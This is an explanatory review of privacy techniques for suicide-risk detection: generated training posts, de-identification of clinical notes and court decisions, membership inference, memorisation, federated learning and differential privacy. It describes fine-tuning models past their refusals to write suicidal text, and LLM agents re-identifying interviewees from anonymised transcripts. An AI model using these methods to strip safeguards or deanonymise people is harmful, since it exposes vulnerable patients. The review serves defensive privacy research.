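Training on generated text alone worked less well than training on real posts from the same source on all three sets, although the team calls the results comparable. The gap on D2S would probably have been wider if the team had not first used an LLM to rewrite that set's figurative tweets in plainer language. Adding generated text to the real posts raised scores by at most two points. Experts approved each generated sentence, but that evidently did not make the collection representative of what people post.

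The strongest case for generated text is in the second row. Classifiers trained on one platform's posts did badly on another's, partly because symptoms are labelled differently in each dataset, and classifiers trained on generated text did better than any of them. So a service with no labelled messages of its own may do better with generated text than with another platform's posts. It could also use GPT-4o to classify the messages, which worked better still, but it would have to send every message to OpenAI. A small classifier trained on GPT-4o's writing can run on the service's own computers.

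Lin and colleagues found a similar gap with a newer generator, GPT-5.2, on a task unrelated to suicide. A classifier trained to identify clients' main needs reached a macro F1 of 0.53 with 30,216 real notes and 0.44, or 83% of that, with 1,895 generated notes. With notes that GPT-5.2 wrote from one-line instructions, it reached only 51% of the real-note score, partly because there were fewer of them. When the two sets of generated notes were the same size, the figures were 56% and 51%.

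### Does generated text protect privacy?

How well synthetic posts protect privacy depends on how much real text the generator was given. If the prompt contains only themes and definitions, as in most of the Ottawa datasets, the company that runs the model receives no posts from the study. The model can still occasionally reproduce sentences from its web training data, which may include forum posts. Researchers also need real posts for testing.

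A model may copy real examples from the prompt into its output, and if the model is hosted, its operator also receives them. The Ottawa team sent its eight Maryland examples to OpenAI. The posts written with these examples made worse training data, so sending the examples reduced privacy somewhat without any benefit.

Iglesias, Bello-Orgaz and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity, Diversity, and Privacy*, tested whether language models copied short Spanish reports from a psychiatric emergency clinic when generating new ones. They ran three models on their own hardware, so they didn't have to send the real reports elsewhere, and put ten real reports in each prompt. They represented the meaning of each report as a list of numbers, and counted a generated report as plagiarised if its cosine distance to the nearest real one was under 0.05. By this measure, 2.3% of the reports generated by Qwen 3.5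 were plagiarised, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 10% for OpenBioLLM.

Iglesias and colleagues conclude that the generated reports preserve patients' privacy, because the average distance was well above 0.05. An average is the wrong figure to rely on, because if one report in ten is nearly identical to a real patient's, the difference in the other nine doesn't protect that patient. But the real reports averaged only 48 characters, and two short diagnoses can match by coincidence. The team could have checked this by measuring how often two real reports from different patients are equally similar.

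Lin and colleagues took more precautions:

1. A model on their own computers extracted facts from the real notes, such as a client's housing problems and the services offered, after software had removed names and other identifiers.
2. They calculated how often these facts occur together and how they change from one visit to the next.
3. They used these statistics to draw up histories for invented clients.
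4. GPT-5.2 turned each history into notes. It also received examples from a pool of 146 real notes, with identifiers removed, to show the style.
5. They searched the results for copied text.

No generated note shared a run of more than eight tokens (words or parts of words) with its examples. Of 210,039 different ten-token sequences in the generated notes, 13 also appeared in the real ones, and all 13 were stock phrases. The team also ran a simple membership test, which checks whether the example notes are closer to the generated notes than other real notes are. The AUC was 0.48 on facts and 0.53 on prose, close to chance.

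These are good results, but they cover only the attacks the team tried. Lin and colleagues say they offer no formal privacy guarantee, which would require a method such as differential privacy that mathematically limits how much one person's data can affect the output. They also require researchers to apply for access to the generated notes.

A generator trained on real records poses the most privacy risk, because its weights may store passages from them. Zhang and colleagues trained their generator on prompts built from 4,000 Weibo comments, after removing only usernames and other direct identifiers. Their raters checked whether the generated comments were suicidal, which does not show whether any repeated a real comment.

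### When a model will not write the text

Developers train many LLMs to respond to talk of suicide with concern and a helpline number. Such replies suit a person in distress but are useless as training data. When Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGLM3-6B for examples of suicidal comments, it replied with a warning and advice to call a hotline. Qwen-7B-Chat, given a suicidal comment and asked for similar ones, repeated that it wanted to live. Raters scored the output on a scale that roughly measures the share that really was suicidal. Without an example in the prompt, ChatGLM3-6B scored 0.55 and Qwen-7B-Chat scored 0.32. With one, both scored 0.72.

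Fine-tuning on the Weibo comments raised the scores to 0.90 and 0.92. It also produced models that write suicidal messages on request and may repeat dangerous details from the comments. Such models need to be kept as secure as the original data.

Models that do comply may soften the language. Kang and colleagues noticed that LLMs avoided direct mentions of suicidal thoughts and wrote vaguer phrases about wanting to disappear. A classifier trained only on such phrases might miss a blunt statement, so the team required half of the sentences to use explicit clinical language. When they dropped this requirement, macro F1 fell by less than a point on each dataset, but macro F1 averages over many symptoms and could hide a larger effect on suicidal ideation.

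### Generated test items

Researchers can also use generated text to test models. For *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* (2025), Holley, Daly and colleagues, most of whom work for the digital health company NeuroFlow, created 125 journal entries in the style of its patients' writing exercises. The entries differ in severity of ideation, length, readability and use of emojis, so a tester can see, for example, whether emojis make a model underrate a serious entry. This would be difficult with real entries because nobody controls what patients write. A company can also publish invented entries without exposing a patient.

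A high score on generated posts, such as the DeepSuiMind posts from Li and colleagues, may only mean that one model can classify another's writing. In the Ottawa experiments, the classifier trained on real data was 10 points more accurate than the one trained on generated posts when both were tested on real people's posts, but 16 points less accurate when both were tested on generated posts. A developer who tested only on generated posts would have chosen the classifier that was less accurate for real users.

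## De-identified hospital notes and court files

Generated posts have been only a partial substitute for real ones, so many researchers take real records and remove details that identify the people described. This de-identification often lets them use hospital notes without asking each patient for consent. A team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched more than 200 million de-identified notes for suicidal ideation and suicide attempts. Two researchers at Stockholm University did something similar with 10,842 court decisions about compulsory care for addiction. Both projects needed few hand-made labels, but they could not rely on removing names to make a record anonymous.

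### How de-identification works

Software usually does most of the work, in four steps:

1. Find the identifiers. Older tools look for patterns, such as the layout of a phone number, and check words against lists of names. Trained models judge each word from its context, and developers can now instruct an LLM to do the same.
2. Remove or replace them. The tool puts either a marker such as [NAME] or an invented name in place of the real one.
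3. Shift the dates. The tool moves every date in one patient's record by the same random number of days. If an invented patient attempted suicide on 10 May and saw a psychiatrist on 24 May, a shift of 100 days puts these events on 30 January and 13 February, still two weeks apart.
4. Check a sample. People read some of the output and count the identifiers that the software missed.

A de-identification tool that works well on one hospital's notes can fail on another's. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model trained on one standard set of notes that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, where dictionary tools found 97%. Reported scores for LLM-based tools are often near perfect, but Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, in *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), found problems with the reproducibility and usefulness of research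 on these tools. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) describes identifiers that both the software and the human annotators missed.

HIPAA gives US hospitals two ways to de-identify records, summarised in IntuitionLabs' *De-Identifying Clinical Notes for LLM Analytics Guide* (2026). Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove 18 categories of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, places smaller than a state, dates more exact than a year, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. Expert Determination requires a qualified statistician to certify that the risk of re-identification is very small. Safe Harbor is easier to audit, but Expert Determination can let a hospital keep details that a study needs.

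Under European law, which has no such list, data count as anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. Records that replace names with codes remain personal data if somebody holds the key.

### What 99% recall leaves behind

Software that finds 99% of the identifiers in a hospital's notes leaves 10,000 behind for every million. That recall is realistic for a good system; in one test on 250 clinical letters, local LLMs reportedly removed about 99.2% of identifiers. If each patient's record contains 20 identifiers and the misses are independent, about 18% of records will still contain at least one identifier (1 − 0.99²⁰). In practice the misses probably cluster, because a tool that doesn't recognise an unusual surname is likely to miss it every time. Clustering would expose fewer records but put more of the risk on patients with uncommon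 names.

A name that redaction misses does not always identify someone. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* (2024) evaluates a tool that redacts names from British reports of suspected drug side effects. It sorts the missed names into those that probably identify a person on their own, those that probably do so together with other details in the report, and those that probably don't identify anyone. A rare surname might fall into the first group and "John" into the last.

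If the software replaces every name it finds with [NAME], any name left in the text must be real. If it inserts invented names instead, the 10,000 real names it missed are mixed with 990,000 invented ones, and a reader can't easily tell which are which.

### Searching 200 million notes

Vanderbilt's Synthetic Derivative is a de-identified copy of the medical centre's real patient records for use in research. Despite its name, it contains no generated notes. *Extraction of echocardiographic data from the electronic medical record* (2014) describes how software removes or disguises names, places, record numbers and social security numbers, and shifts dates by up to six months. Researchers need ethics board approval and a signed agreement to use it.

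In *Improving ascertainment of suicidal ideation and suicide attempt with natural language processing*, Bejan, Ripperger and colleagues (2022) treated detection as a search problem, which needs no labelled training examples. They ran word2vec, a program that learns which words appear in similar contexts, on 10 million notes. Starting from "suicide" and "suicidal", they looked up the closest words, kept useful ones such as "ideation" and "self-harm", and repeated the process. They then wrote search phrases such as "wanting to end his life", with separate lists for ideation and attempts.

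The search program joined each patient's notes into one long document and gave every phrase a weight:

weight = times the phrase appears in the patient's notes × log(all patients ÷ patients whose notes contain the phrase)

The logarithm gives rare phrases more weight. It is 4.6 for a phrase that appears in the notes of 1 in 100 patients, and 0.7 for a phrase that appears in the notes of half the patients. The program ranked patients by how closely their weights matched the search list.

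It returned 187,047 patients for ideation and 52,738 for attempts. Clinicians routinely ask about suicidal thoughts and write down the answer, so for half of the patients on the ideation list, every mention was a denial, such as "patient denied suicidal ideation". This was true of only 5% of the attempt list. Bejan and colleagues therefore also produced rankings that excluded patients with only denials.

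To check the ranking, two reviewers read the complete records of the top 200 patients on each list, and a clinician settled disagreements. The team did the same for 200 random patients with a relevant ICD-10 code, a diagnostic code that hospitals enter mainly for billing. Agreement between the reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.72 for ideation and 0.80 for attempts.

| Patients reviewed | Precision, ideation | Precision, attempts |
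|---|---|---|
| Top 200 from the text search | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Those in the top 200 with no diagnostic code | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| Random 200 with an ICD-10 code | 96% | 85% |

An earlier Vanderbilt review of more than 5,500 charts had put the precision of the older ICD-9 codes for attempts at only 59%.

This comparison favours the search because it compares the strongest matches with a random sample of coded patients. The clearest benefit, shown in the second row, is that the search found patients who could not have been found by their codes. Only 13% of the ideation list had a relevant code, though the denials account for some of that gap.

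The paper's headline score is less informative than its precision. The abstract reports an AUROC of 98.6 for ideation, but the results section gives that number as the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ordering would score about 98.5 on that measure, because its score is roughly the share of true cases, and 197 of the 200 patients were true cases.

Nobody measured recall, because the reviewers did not read the records of patients whom the search had left out. The labels also cover a patient's whole lifetime, so a patient who attempted suicide in 1998 and is well today counts as a case. This makes the system better suited to research on who has ever been suicidal than to identifying which patients on a ward are suicidal now.

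The reviewers had read the charts of 1,000 people, 0.5% of the ideation list. Psychiatric questionnaires in the records supplied another 8,792 yes-or-no answers. To label everyone else, the team gave each patient a probability of being a case, which fell from 1 at the top of the ranking to 0 at the bottom. If the patient had a diagnostic code with a known precision higher than that probability, the team used the precision instead. A program then drew each patient's label at random according to the resulting probability.

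On this basis the team estimated that at least 90% of the top 1,321 patients for ideation were true cases. That estimate depends partly on the assumed probabilities, because nobody had reviewed 952 of these patients.

The final group had 22,218 people with ideation, and 15,548 (70%) entered only at the last step, when the team added everyone with an ICD-10 code. So the text search mostly served to find cases the codes had missed and to confirm others.

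### Swedish court files

Sweden's Care of Abusers Act lets a court order compulsory care for someone whose substance use seriously endangers them or other people. In *Transforming Sensitive Documents into Quantitative Data*, Ledberg and Thalén (2025) collected the 10,842 decisions (56,597 pages) that Swedish administrative courts issued under the act from July 2012 to June 2024. The decisions name the person and often describe their health and family. People leaving this care have a high risk of death, so the researchers wanted to know which decisions mentioned suicidal ideation or a past suicide attempt.

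Their system runs on a single workstation:

1. Mistral Small 3, an open-weight LLM, reads each decision and writes an English summary under fixed headings. The mental health heading asks for suicide attempts and ideation. The prompt tells the model to replace the person's name with "N.N.".
2. Other software searches the summaries for remaining names, street addresses, personal identity numbers and full birth dates. It sometimes took Wernicke-Korsakoff syndrome, a brain disorder linked to heavy drinking, for a person, so the researchers checked the flagged names by hand.
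3. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning.
4. The researchers read 550 random summaries and label each as mentioning suicidal ideation or a past attempt, or not.
5. A logistic regression learns from these labels and gives each of the other 10,292 summaries a probability.

The first step takes about 15 seconds per decision, or roughly 45 hours for all of them.

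On summaries held out of training, the area under the model's precision-recall curve was 0.8, which is roughly its average precision as the threshold is lowered until it finds every case. One of the researchers then read another 500 summaries, half of which the model had given a probability above 50% and half below. The share that mentioned suicide rose steadily with the model's probability, which is good evidence that the model ranks unseen summaries sensibly.

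These tests cannot detect anything the summaries left out, because both the model and the human readers worked from the summaries, which were on average about 75% shorter than the originals. If Mistral dropped a sentence about an overdose ten years ago, or wrote "suicide attempt" where the court had described an accident, the label and the prediction would probably agree and both be wrong. The system also doesn't separate ideation from attempts, or recent attempts from old ones.

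An experiment by Ledberg and Thalén bears indirectly on this. They tested whether a model could identify the 8.5% of original decisions that contained keywords for a suicide attempt. The area under the curve was 0.48 with embeddings of the Swedish originals and 0.60 with embeddings of the summaries, against about 0.085 for guessing. The summaries therefore made the information easier to use, perhaps because the embedding model had not been trained on Swedish. Having someone read a few hundred originals beside their summaries would be a better check of what the summaries lost.

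To check privacy, the researchers read 542 summaries and found nothing that identified anyone. That result is statistically compatible with identifying details in up to about 0.55% of the whole collection, or 60 summaries. The researchers also searched all the summaries automatically for the name and identity number of the person in each case, found one leftover number and deleted it. This search would not have caught the names of relatives.

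The larger problem is that the summaries deliberately include the date, the court, and the person's age and sex, which the prompt asks for. Twelve courts issued these decisions over twelve years, averaging about 75 per court per year, or three every two weeks, so a court and a date will often identify a single case. Under Swedish law, anyone can ask for a copy of a court decision, so somebody with a summary could probably obtain the original, which includes the person's name. Ledberg and Thalén share the court documents only with researchers who have ethical approval, and the summaries need similar protection.

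### Asking a local model directly

Prompting an LLM needs no search phrases, and researchers have tried it on clinical notes with models that run on the hospital's own computers.

Wiest, Verhees and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of suicidality from medical text using privacy-preserving large language models*, used three versions of Llama 2 to identify suicidal patients from 100 admission notes from a psychiatric ward in Dresden. With no examples in the prompt, two versions found 85% and 88% of the suicidal patients but also flagged more than a third of the others. Emgerman, a version adapted to German, wrongly flagged almost nobody but found only 43% of the suicidal patients. Adding three invented examples to the prompt raised its recall to 83%, with a false-alarm rate of 8%. Prompting it to explain its reasoning before answering cut recall to 17%.

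The examples probably changed how much evidence Emgerman needed to label a note "suicidal", much as the choice of instruction did for GPT-5 on implicit posts. Wiest and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and prompt on the same 100 notes and reported the best, so that combination will probably score somewhat lower on new notes.

Kormilitzin, Joyce and colleagues, in *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records* (2026), ran a newer model, Gemma3-27b, on notes from an NHS mental health trust in Oxford. They used labelled notes to refine the prompt but didn't fine-tune the model. It detected self-harm, which includes injury without any wish to die, with 92% precision and recall. It was weaker on timing, recognising 75% of the 51 test notes about self-harm in the previous 90 days. This gap is serious because the risk of suicide is highest soon after an episode.

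The recall of 92% probably overstates what the model would achieve across a whole hospital. The experts labelled 1,352 notes that a smaller Gemma model had picked out as seeming to mention self-harm, so the test excluded any mentions that the smaller model missed. Labels were still useful, since a fine-tuned RoBERTa was only slightly worse overall (a weighted F1 of 0.85 against 0.88) and slightly better at separating recent self-harm from everything else.

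Zero-shot prompting also struggled with text that patients wrote themselves. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (2026) used de-identified text that teenagers had typed on their phones. When the researchers tried GPT-4o mini on several texts without labelled examples, it did not separate suicidal language well from signs of depression or anxiety, so they added eight labelled examples to the prompt.

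### How a note without names can identify someone

A hospital note could contain no name, date or address and still identify the patient to most people in her district, for example if it described a 34-year-old dairy farmer with triplets whose husband died in a barn fire. More ordinary facts can also identify people. The privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney estimated, in work cited by Lermen and colleagues, that a postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans.

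Safe Harbor removes postcodes and birth dates, but a model may be able to guess them from what remains. Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Paradox of De-identification* (2026), using 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital. They de-identified the notes with Philter, a common tool, and fine-tuned BERT to predict six details from the remaining text: the patient's sex, part of the city, type of insurance and neighbourhood income, and the year and month of the note.

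The model predicted the patient's sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. In predicting which part of the city the patient lived in, it had an AUC of 0.78 on de-identified notes, 0.83 on the original notes and 0.59 when given only the diagnosis. So most of the clues to where a patient lived survived de-identification.

The team then simulated an attacker who looks up the predicted traits in a database of all the patients and picks one matching person at random. With the best settings, the attacker found the right patient 0.34% of the time. An attacker who instead guessed the most common value of each trait succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time.

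The risk depends on the attacker. This one had notes with known traits to learn from and a complete list of patients, which few outsiders would have. But a real attacker could check the candidates against social media and use a larger, newer model than BERT, which dates from 2018.

Jiang and colleagues also apply the 0.34% to all 278 million urban Americans and conclude that more than 800,000 people could be exposed. This step is not sound because a larger database contains more people with the same traits, which lowers the chance of picking the right one unless the attacker also has finer details.

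LLM agents with web search can look up the details one by one. Lermen and colleagues also tested an agent on 33 interviews in which scientists discussed past research, drawn from 125 that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could not fully verify them. Scientists are easy to identify because their projects appear in published papers. A hospital patient usually leaves less public information to match, but a death by suicide may lead to an obituary or an inquest report.

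Writing style can also identify people. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), LLMs picked the author of an anonymised scientific paper from a few candidates 42% of the time, against 11% for human researchers, though the LLMs could use the ideas in the text as well as the style. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) identified who wrote news articles partly from measurements of style, and made the writers harder to identify by having a model rewrite the text. The style of a hospital note is mostly the clinician's, so this risk is smaller for patients than for people who post on forums.

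LLMs can also infer personal traits without naming anyone. *SPARC* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which LLMs inferred traits from the posts of 520 real Reddit users. The researchers withheld the data because the profiles were too sensitive.

### What de-identification costs a classifier

Identifiers sometimes carry evidence of risk. For example, an invented note dated 2 March might read "says she won't be here for her birthday on 9 March". Deleting both dates removes the most urgent fact in the note, that her birthday is seven days away. Shifting both dates by the same amount preserves that interval but hides the time of year. *Phenomewide Association Study of Health Outcomes Associated With the Genetic Correlates* (2024), a vitamin D study that used the Synthetic Derivative, could not reliably look for seasonal patterns, and a study of seasonal changes in suicide attempts would have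 the same problem.

De-identification can also remove labels. Bejan and colleagues considered the psychiatric questionnaires an ideal source, and all ten they checked matched the patients' charts. But the Synthetic Derivative included only some of the questionnaires, because Vanderbilt could not de-identify all such forms at scale without risking re-identification.

*Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health* (2024) tested GPT-4 on a different task, finding housing problems in 539 medical notes before and after de-identification. Recall fell and precision rose in every comparison, including when the researchers left the dates unshifted. In a suicide screen, a similar gain in precision would not make up for the lost recall.

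Cui, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data*, trained classifiers to detect suicide risk in recordings of 1,223 Chinese adolescents, about half of whom were at risk according to a clinical interview. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for at-risk adolescents and the accuracy for the others, and guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.668 on the original voices and between 0.604 and 0.663 after five methods of disguising them. The method that reduced accuracy least was to transcribe the speech and have a synthetic voice read the transcript, which suggests that most of the useful evidence was in the words.

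The same method did much worse on 154 calls to a Beijing crisis hotline, where balanced accuracy for three levels of crisis fell from 0.765 to 0.633. Masking only names, places and phone numbers in the calls caused no statistically significant loss. With so few calls, the test could easily have missed a loss of several points.

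## FedMentor: training a shared model without pooling the text

Instead of de-identifying its text, a hospital or helpline could train a model on the original text on its own computers and share only the model. *FedMentor* (Sarwar and Roy Dipta, 2025) combines two techniques meant to make this safer. Federated learning lets several organisations train one model while each keeps its own text, and differential privacy adds random noise so that the result reveals little about any one person. FedMentor fine-tunes small LLMs to write supportive replies to distressed people, not to detect suicidal ideation, but a team could train a classifier the same way.

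### What a trained model can give away

A model usually fits the texts it learned from a little better than texts it has never seen. A membership inference test uses this difference to work out whether a particular text was in the training set:

1. The attacker takes a text they already have, such as a copy of someone's post.
2. They compute the model's average penalty per word on it, using the same −log *p* as in training.
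3. If the penalty is unusually low, they conclude that the model trained on the text.

Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tried this on Llemr, an LLM fine-tuned on de-identified hospital records. They compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training set with 10,000 others. The average penalty was 1.96 for the training pairs and 2.22 for the others, but the two groups overlapped so much that the test's AUC was only 0.54. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test identified 1.5% of the training pairs.

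A classifier can reveal which examples it was trained on. Sawhney, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *How Much User Context Do We Need?*, tested this by attacking classifiers they had trained to recognise suicidal tweets. They measured leakage as the share of training examples that the attack identified minus its false-alarm rate, so 0 means the attack is useless and 1 means it is perfect. Leakage was 0.19 for a classifier that read one tweet and 0.38 for one that also read the user's earlier tweets. If a training set consists of patients who attempted suicide, anyone who learns that a patient is in it also learns of the attempt.

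A model that writes text can also reproduce passages from its training data. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small American family practices, leaving the names in. They then had it write notes about particular patients, varying how much the attacker knew. With only public facts, such as age, occupation and number of children, the model copied very little and revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. With the details on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice), 95.9% of its notes contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's real notes. The notes it wrote also revealed HIV (AUC 0.82) and abortion (AUC 0.91).

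Some of the copied text (36%) was harmless standard wording such as "negative for chest pain". To study the worst case, the team trained the model only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis. These diagnoses included depression and bipolar disorder but not suicidal ideation. Clinicians often paste old notes into new ones, so the model saw the same sentences many times, which encourages memorisation. Still, a hospital that trained a model this way could not safely share it with anyone who was not allowed to read the notes.

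Training for less time only partly prevents memorisation. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that memorisation grows with the size of the model and the number of passes through the data, and that it can begin while the model is still improving on unseen text. Stopping when that improvement ends, as is usual, may therefore be too late.

### Federated learning step by step

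In federated learning, a central server coordinates training while the participants, called clients, hold the text. A client can be a hospital or a single phone.

1. The server sends every client a copy of the current model.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own labelled text.
3. Each client sends back the changed weights, or the difference from the weights it received.
4. The server averages the results, usually giving each client a say in proportion to its amount of data.
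5. The server sends out the averaged model, and the round begins again.

Suppose a helpline has 8,000 labelled messages and a hospital has 2,000. If one of the model's weights is 0.50 after the helpline's training and 0.40 after the hospital's, the new shared value is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 0.48.

Ji, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Transferring via Model Aggregation for Online Social Care*, used this approach to detect suicidal ideation. They considered private chats too sensitive to collect, so they trained on public posts from Reddit and Twitter instead. They shuffled 39,600 Reddit posts and divided them among 99 simulated users, 400 each, and did the same with 10,200 tweets and 102 users. Their way of averaging the models beat two simpler ones. However, shuffling gave every simulated user a similar mix of posts, and nearly half of the Reddit posts contained suicidal ideation.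 Most real phones would contain no suicidal ideation and a few would contain a lot, which makes averaging much harder.

The server never receives the text, but the updates it receives depend on that text. In many models each word has its own row of weights, which training changes when the word appears. By comparing the rows before and after training, the server can sometimes tell which words a client's messages contained. *FedTherapist* (Shin, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which attackers reconstructed whole sentences from updates. The FedTherapist system trains separate models on what people write at home and elsewhere, so an update to the home model alone would suggest that the person had stayed home.

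Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server. In a simple version, two phones agree on a secret random number, say 17. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the server receives two meaningless numbers whose sum is correct. This protects the updates in transit, but the finished model can still memorise text. If only two hospitals take part, each can also recover the other's update by subtracting its own from the total.

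### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much the result of a computation can depend on any one record. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except for one person's record. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Epsilon (ε) is the privacy budget. At ε = 0, the results would be equally likely with or without the person's data, and a larger ε lets the two cases differ more. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for outcomes that break this limit, and researchers usually set it below 1 divided by the number of records.

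Sawhney and colleagues mention a method that survey researchers have used for sensitive questions since the 1960s. Suppose a survey asks whether people have ever attempted suicide. Each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who has made an attempt says yes with probability ¾, and someone who hasn't says yes with probability ¼. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can be sure from a single yes whether that person has made an attempt, but the survey can still estimate the overall rate. If 30% of people say yes, about 10% have made an attempt, because 0.25 + 0.10 ÷ 2 = 0.30.

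The definition also limits membership tests. The table gives the most training examples that any test could identify at a false-alarm rate of 1%, ignoring δ.

| ε | e^ε | Most training examples found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 5 | 148 | 99% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually do much less well. But an ε of 5 guarantees almost nothing by itself.

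### How to train with noise

The usual method modifies ordinary training in five steps:

1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. For each example, compute the gradient, the change in the model's weights that would most quickly reduce the penalty on that example.
3. Clip it. If the gradient is longer than a limit *C*, shrink it to length *C*, so that no example can have more than a fixed influence.
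4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with a standard deviation of σ × *C* to every weight's total, divide by the batch size and update the model.
5. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop when the budget is spent.

*DP-CARE* (Karpontinis and Soufleri, 2025) trained a classifier to recognise stress in Reddit posts with a clipping limit of 1, a σ of 1.1 and batches of 64. One post can add at most 1 to the total in any direction, which the noise of 1.1 largely hides. But if many of the 64 posts push the model in the same direction, their sum can be far larger than the noise. The model can therefore learn what the posts have in common but very little that is specific to any one of them.

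The cumulative privacy loss, ε, reached 1.13 after one pass through the data and 2.85 after ten. The F1 for stressful posts was 78.1%, compared with 80.6% without noise. The private classifier misclassified 39% of the non-stressful posts as stressful.

This loss was small largely because Karpontinis and Soufleri left a pretrained model, MentalBERT, unchanged and trained only a final layer with 1,538 weights. The noise across those weights has a length of about 43 (1.1 × √1,538), while the 64 clipped gradients can add up to a length of 64. If they had trained all 109 million weights, the noise would have had a length of about 11,500. However, the guarantee covers only the stress posts, not the people's posts about mental health that MentalBERT had already learned from without this protection.

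An earlier test had much worse results. Basu, Singha Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Differential Privacy and Federated Learning for BERT Models*, trained four BERT-type models on 2,477 tweets to detect signs of depression. RoBERTa's accuracy was 84% without differential privacy noise and between 40% and 56% with it. It was lowest at the loosest privacy budget, ε = 15, where it should have been highest. Repeated runs of the same setting often differed by 20 points, so the private models had probably learned very little. Without differential privacy, spreading the tweets over ten simulated clients lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by about 4 points when the clients had similar data and 9 when they did not.

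### Protecting a post or a person

The formula protects whatever the two datasets differ by. If they differ by one post, the guarantee is much weaker for someone who wrote many. In the simplest calculation, the ε for a group of records is the ε for one record multiplied by the number of records. A seemingly strict budget of 0.1 per post therefore allows an ε of 14 for someone with 140 posts, about the average in the Maryland dataset, and an ε that high gives no useful protection.

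To protect a person, the training program has to clip everything that person contributed as a single unit. Federated learning on phones suits this because each phone normally belongs to one person, so the program can clip the phone's whole update. Sawhney and colleagues came close to protecting each person in a different way. Each of their training examples combined a tweet with its author's earlier tweets, and nearly everyone had just one example, since the 34,306 labelled tweets came from 32,558 people. Neither approach fully protects people whom others write about, such as a man whose sister and two friends all post about his suicide attempt.

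### Why small datasets pay more

Part of the protection comes from choosing batches at random, because an observer who sees the result of one training step does not know whether a particular person was in that batch. A batch of 64 contains 11% of the people in a dataset of 561, the size of the Ottawa team's real training set, but 0.064% of the people in a dataset of 100,000.

If both projects make ten passes through their data with a σ of 1.1, each person takes part about ten times, out of 88 steps in the small project and more than 15,000 in the large one. A rough calculation with δ at 1 in 100,000 puts ε at about 6 for the small project's 561 people and well below 1 for the large project's 100,000. To bring its ε down to 1, the small project would need about four times as much noise, and it has fewer examples to learn from, so differential privacy harms training most where labelled text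 is scarcest.

Performance drops more on rare categories than on common ones, for a similar reason. About 12% of the tweets that Sawhney and colleagues used expressed suicidal intent. With a strict privacy budget of 0.74, recall on those tweets fell from 0.71 to 0.61 and precision from 0.65 to 0.53. When the researchers made suicidal tweets even rarer, recall dropped faster at strict budgets than at loose ones.

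The table shows leakage and macro F1 on the tweets at different budgets.

| Classifier reads | Measure | No noise | ε ≈ 2.6 | ε ≈ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tweet | Leakage | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One tweet | Macro F1 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Tweet and history | Leakage | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Tweet and history | Macro F1 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Sawhney and colleagues use these results to argue against relying on data minimisation, the legal principle of collecting no more than necessary. The first classifier was not private even though it read only a single tweet, and it scored lower with no noise (0.54) than the second did under a strict privacy budget (0.62). The researchers are right that using less data does not guarantee privacy. But the second classifier still lost 0.13 to the noise, and training it requires collecting years of each person's tweets. Differentially private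 training does nothing to prevent a leak of those tweets, which would do far more harm than a leak from the model.

### How FedMentor works

Sarwar and Roy Dipta treated each of three public sets of labelled Reddit posts as one client. They gave a stricter budget, and so more noise, to the posts they considered most sensitive. The last column is the largest standard deviation of the noise each client added to its update.

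| Client | Subject | Posts | ε | Largest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRF | Feeling like a burden, or that one doesn't belong | 3,522 | 0.5 | 0.024 |
| MultiWD | Six aspects of wellbeing | 3,281 | 1.5 | 0.008 |
| Dreaddit | Stress | 3,553 | 2.0 | 0.006 |

IRF is the most closely related of the three to suicide, since a leading psychological theory treats these two feelings as causes of suicidal desire. The other two budgets are harder to explain, because Sarwar and Roy Dipta call the stress posts more sensitive than the wellbeing posts but give them the looser budget.

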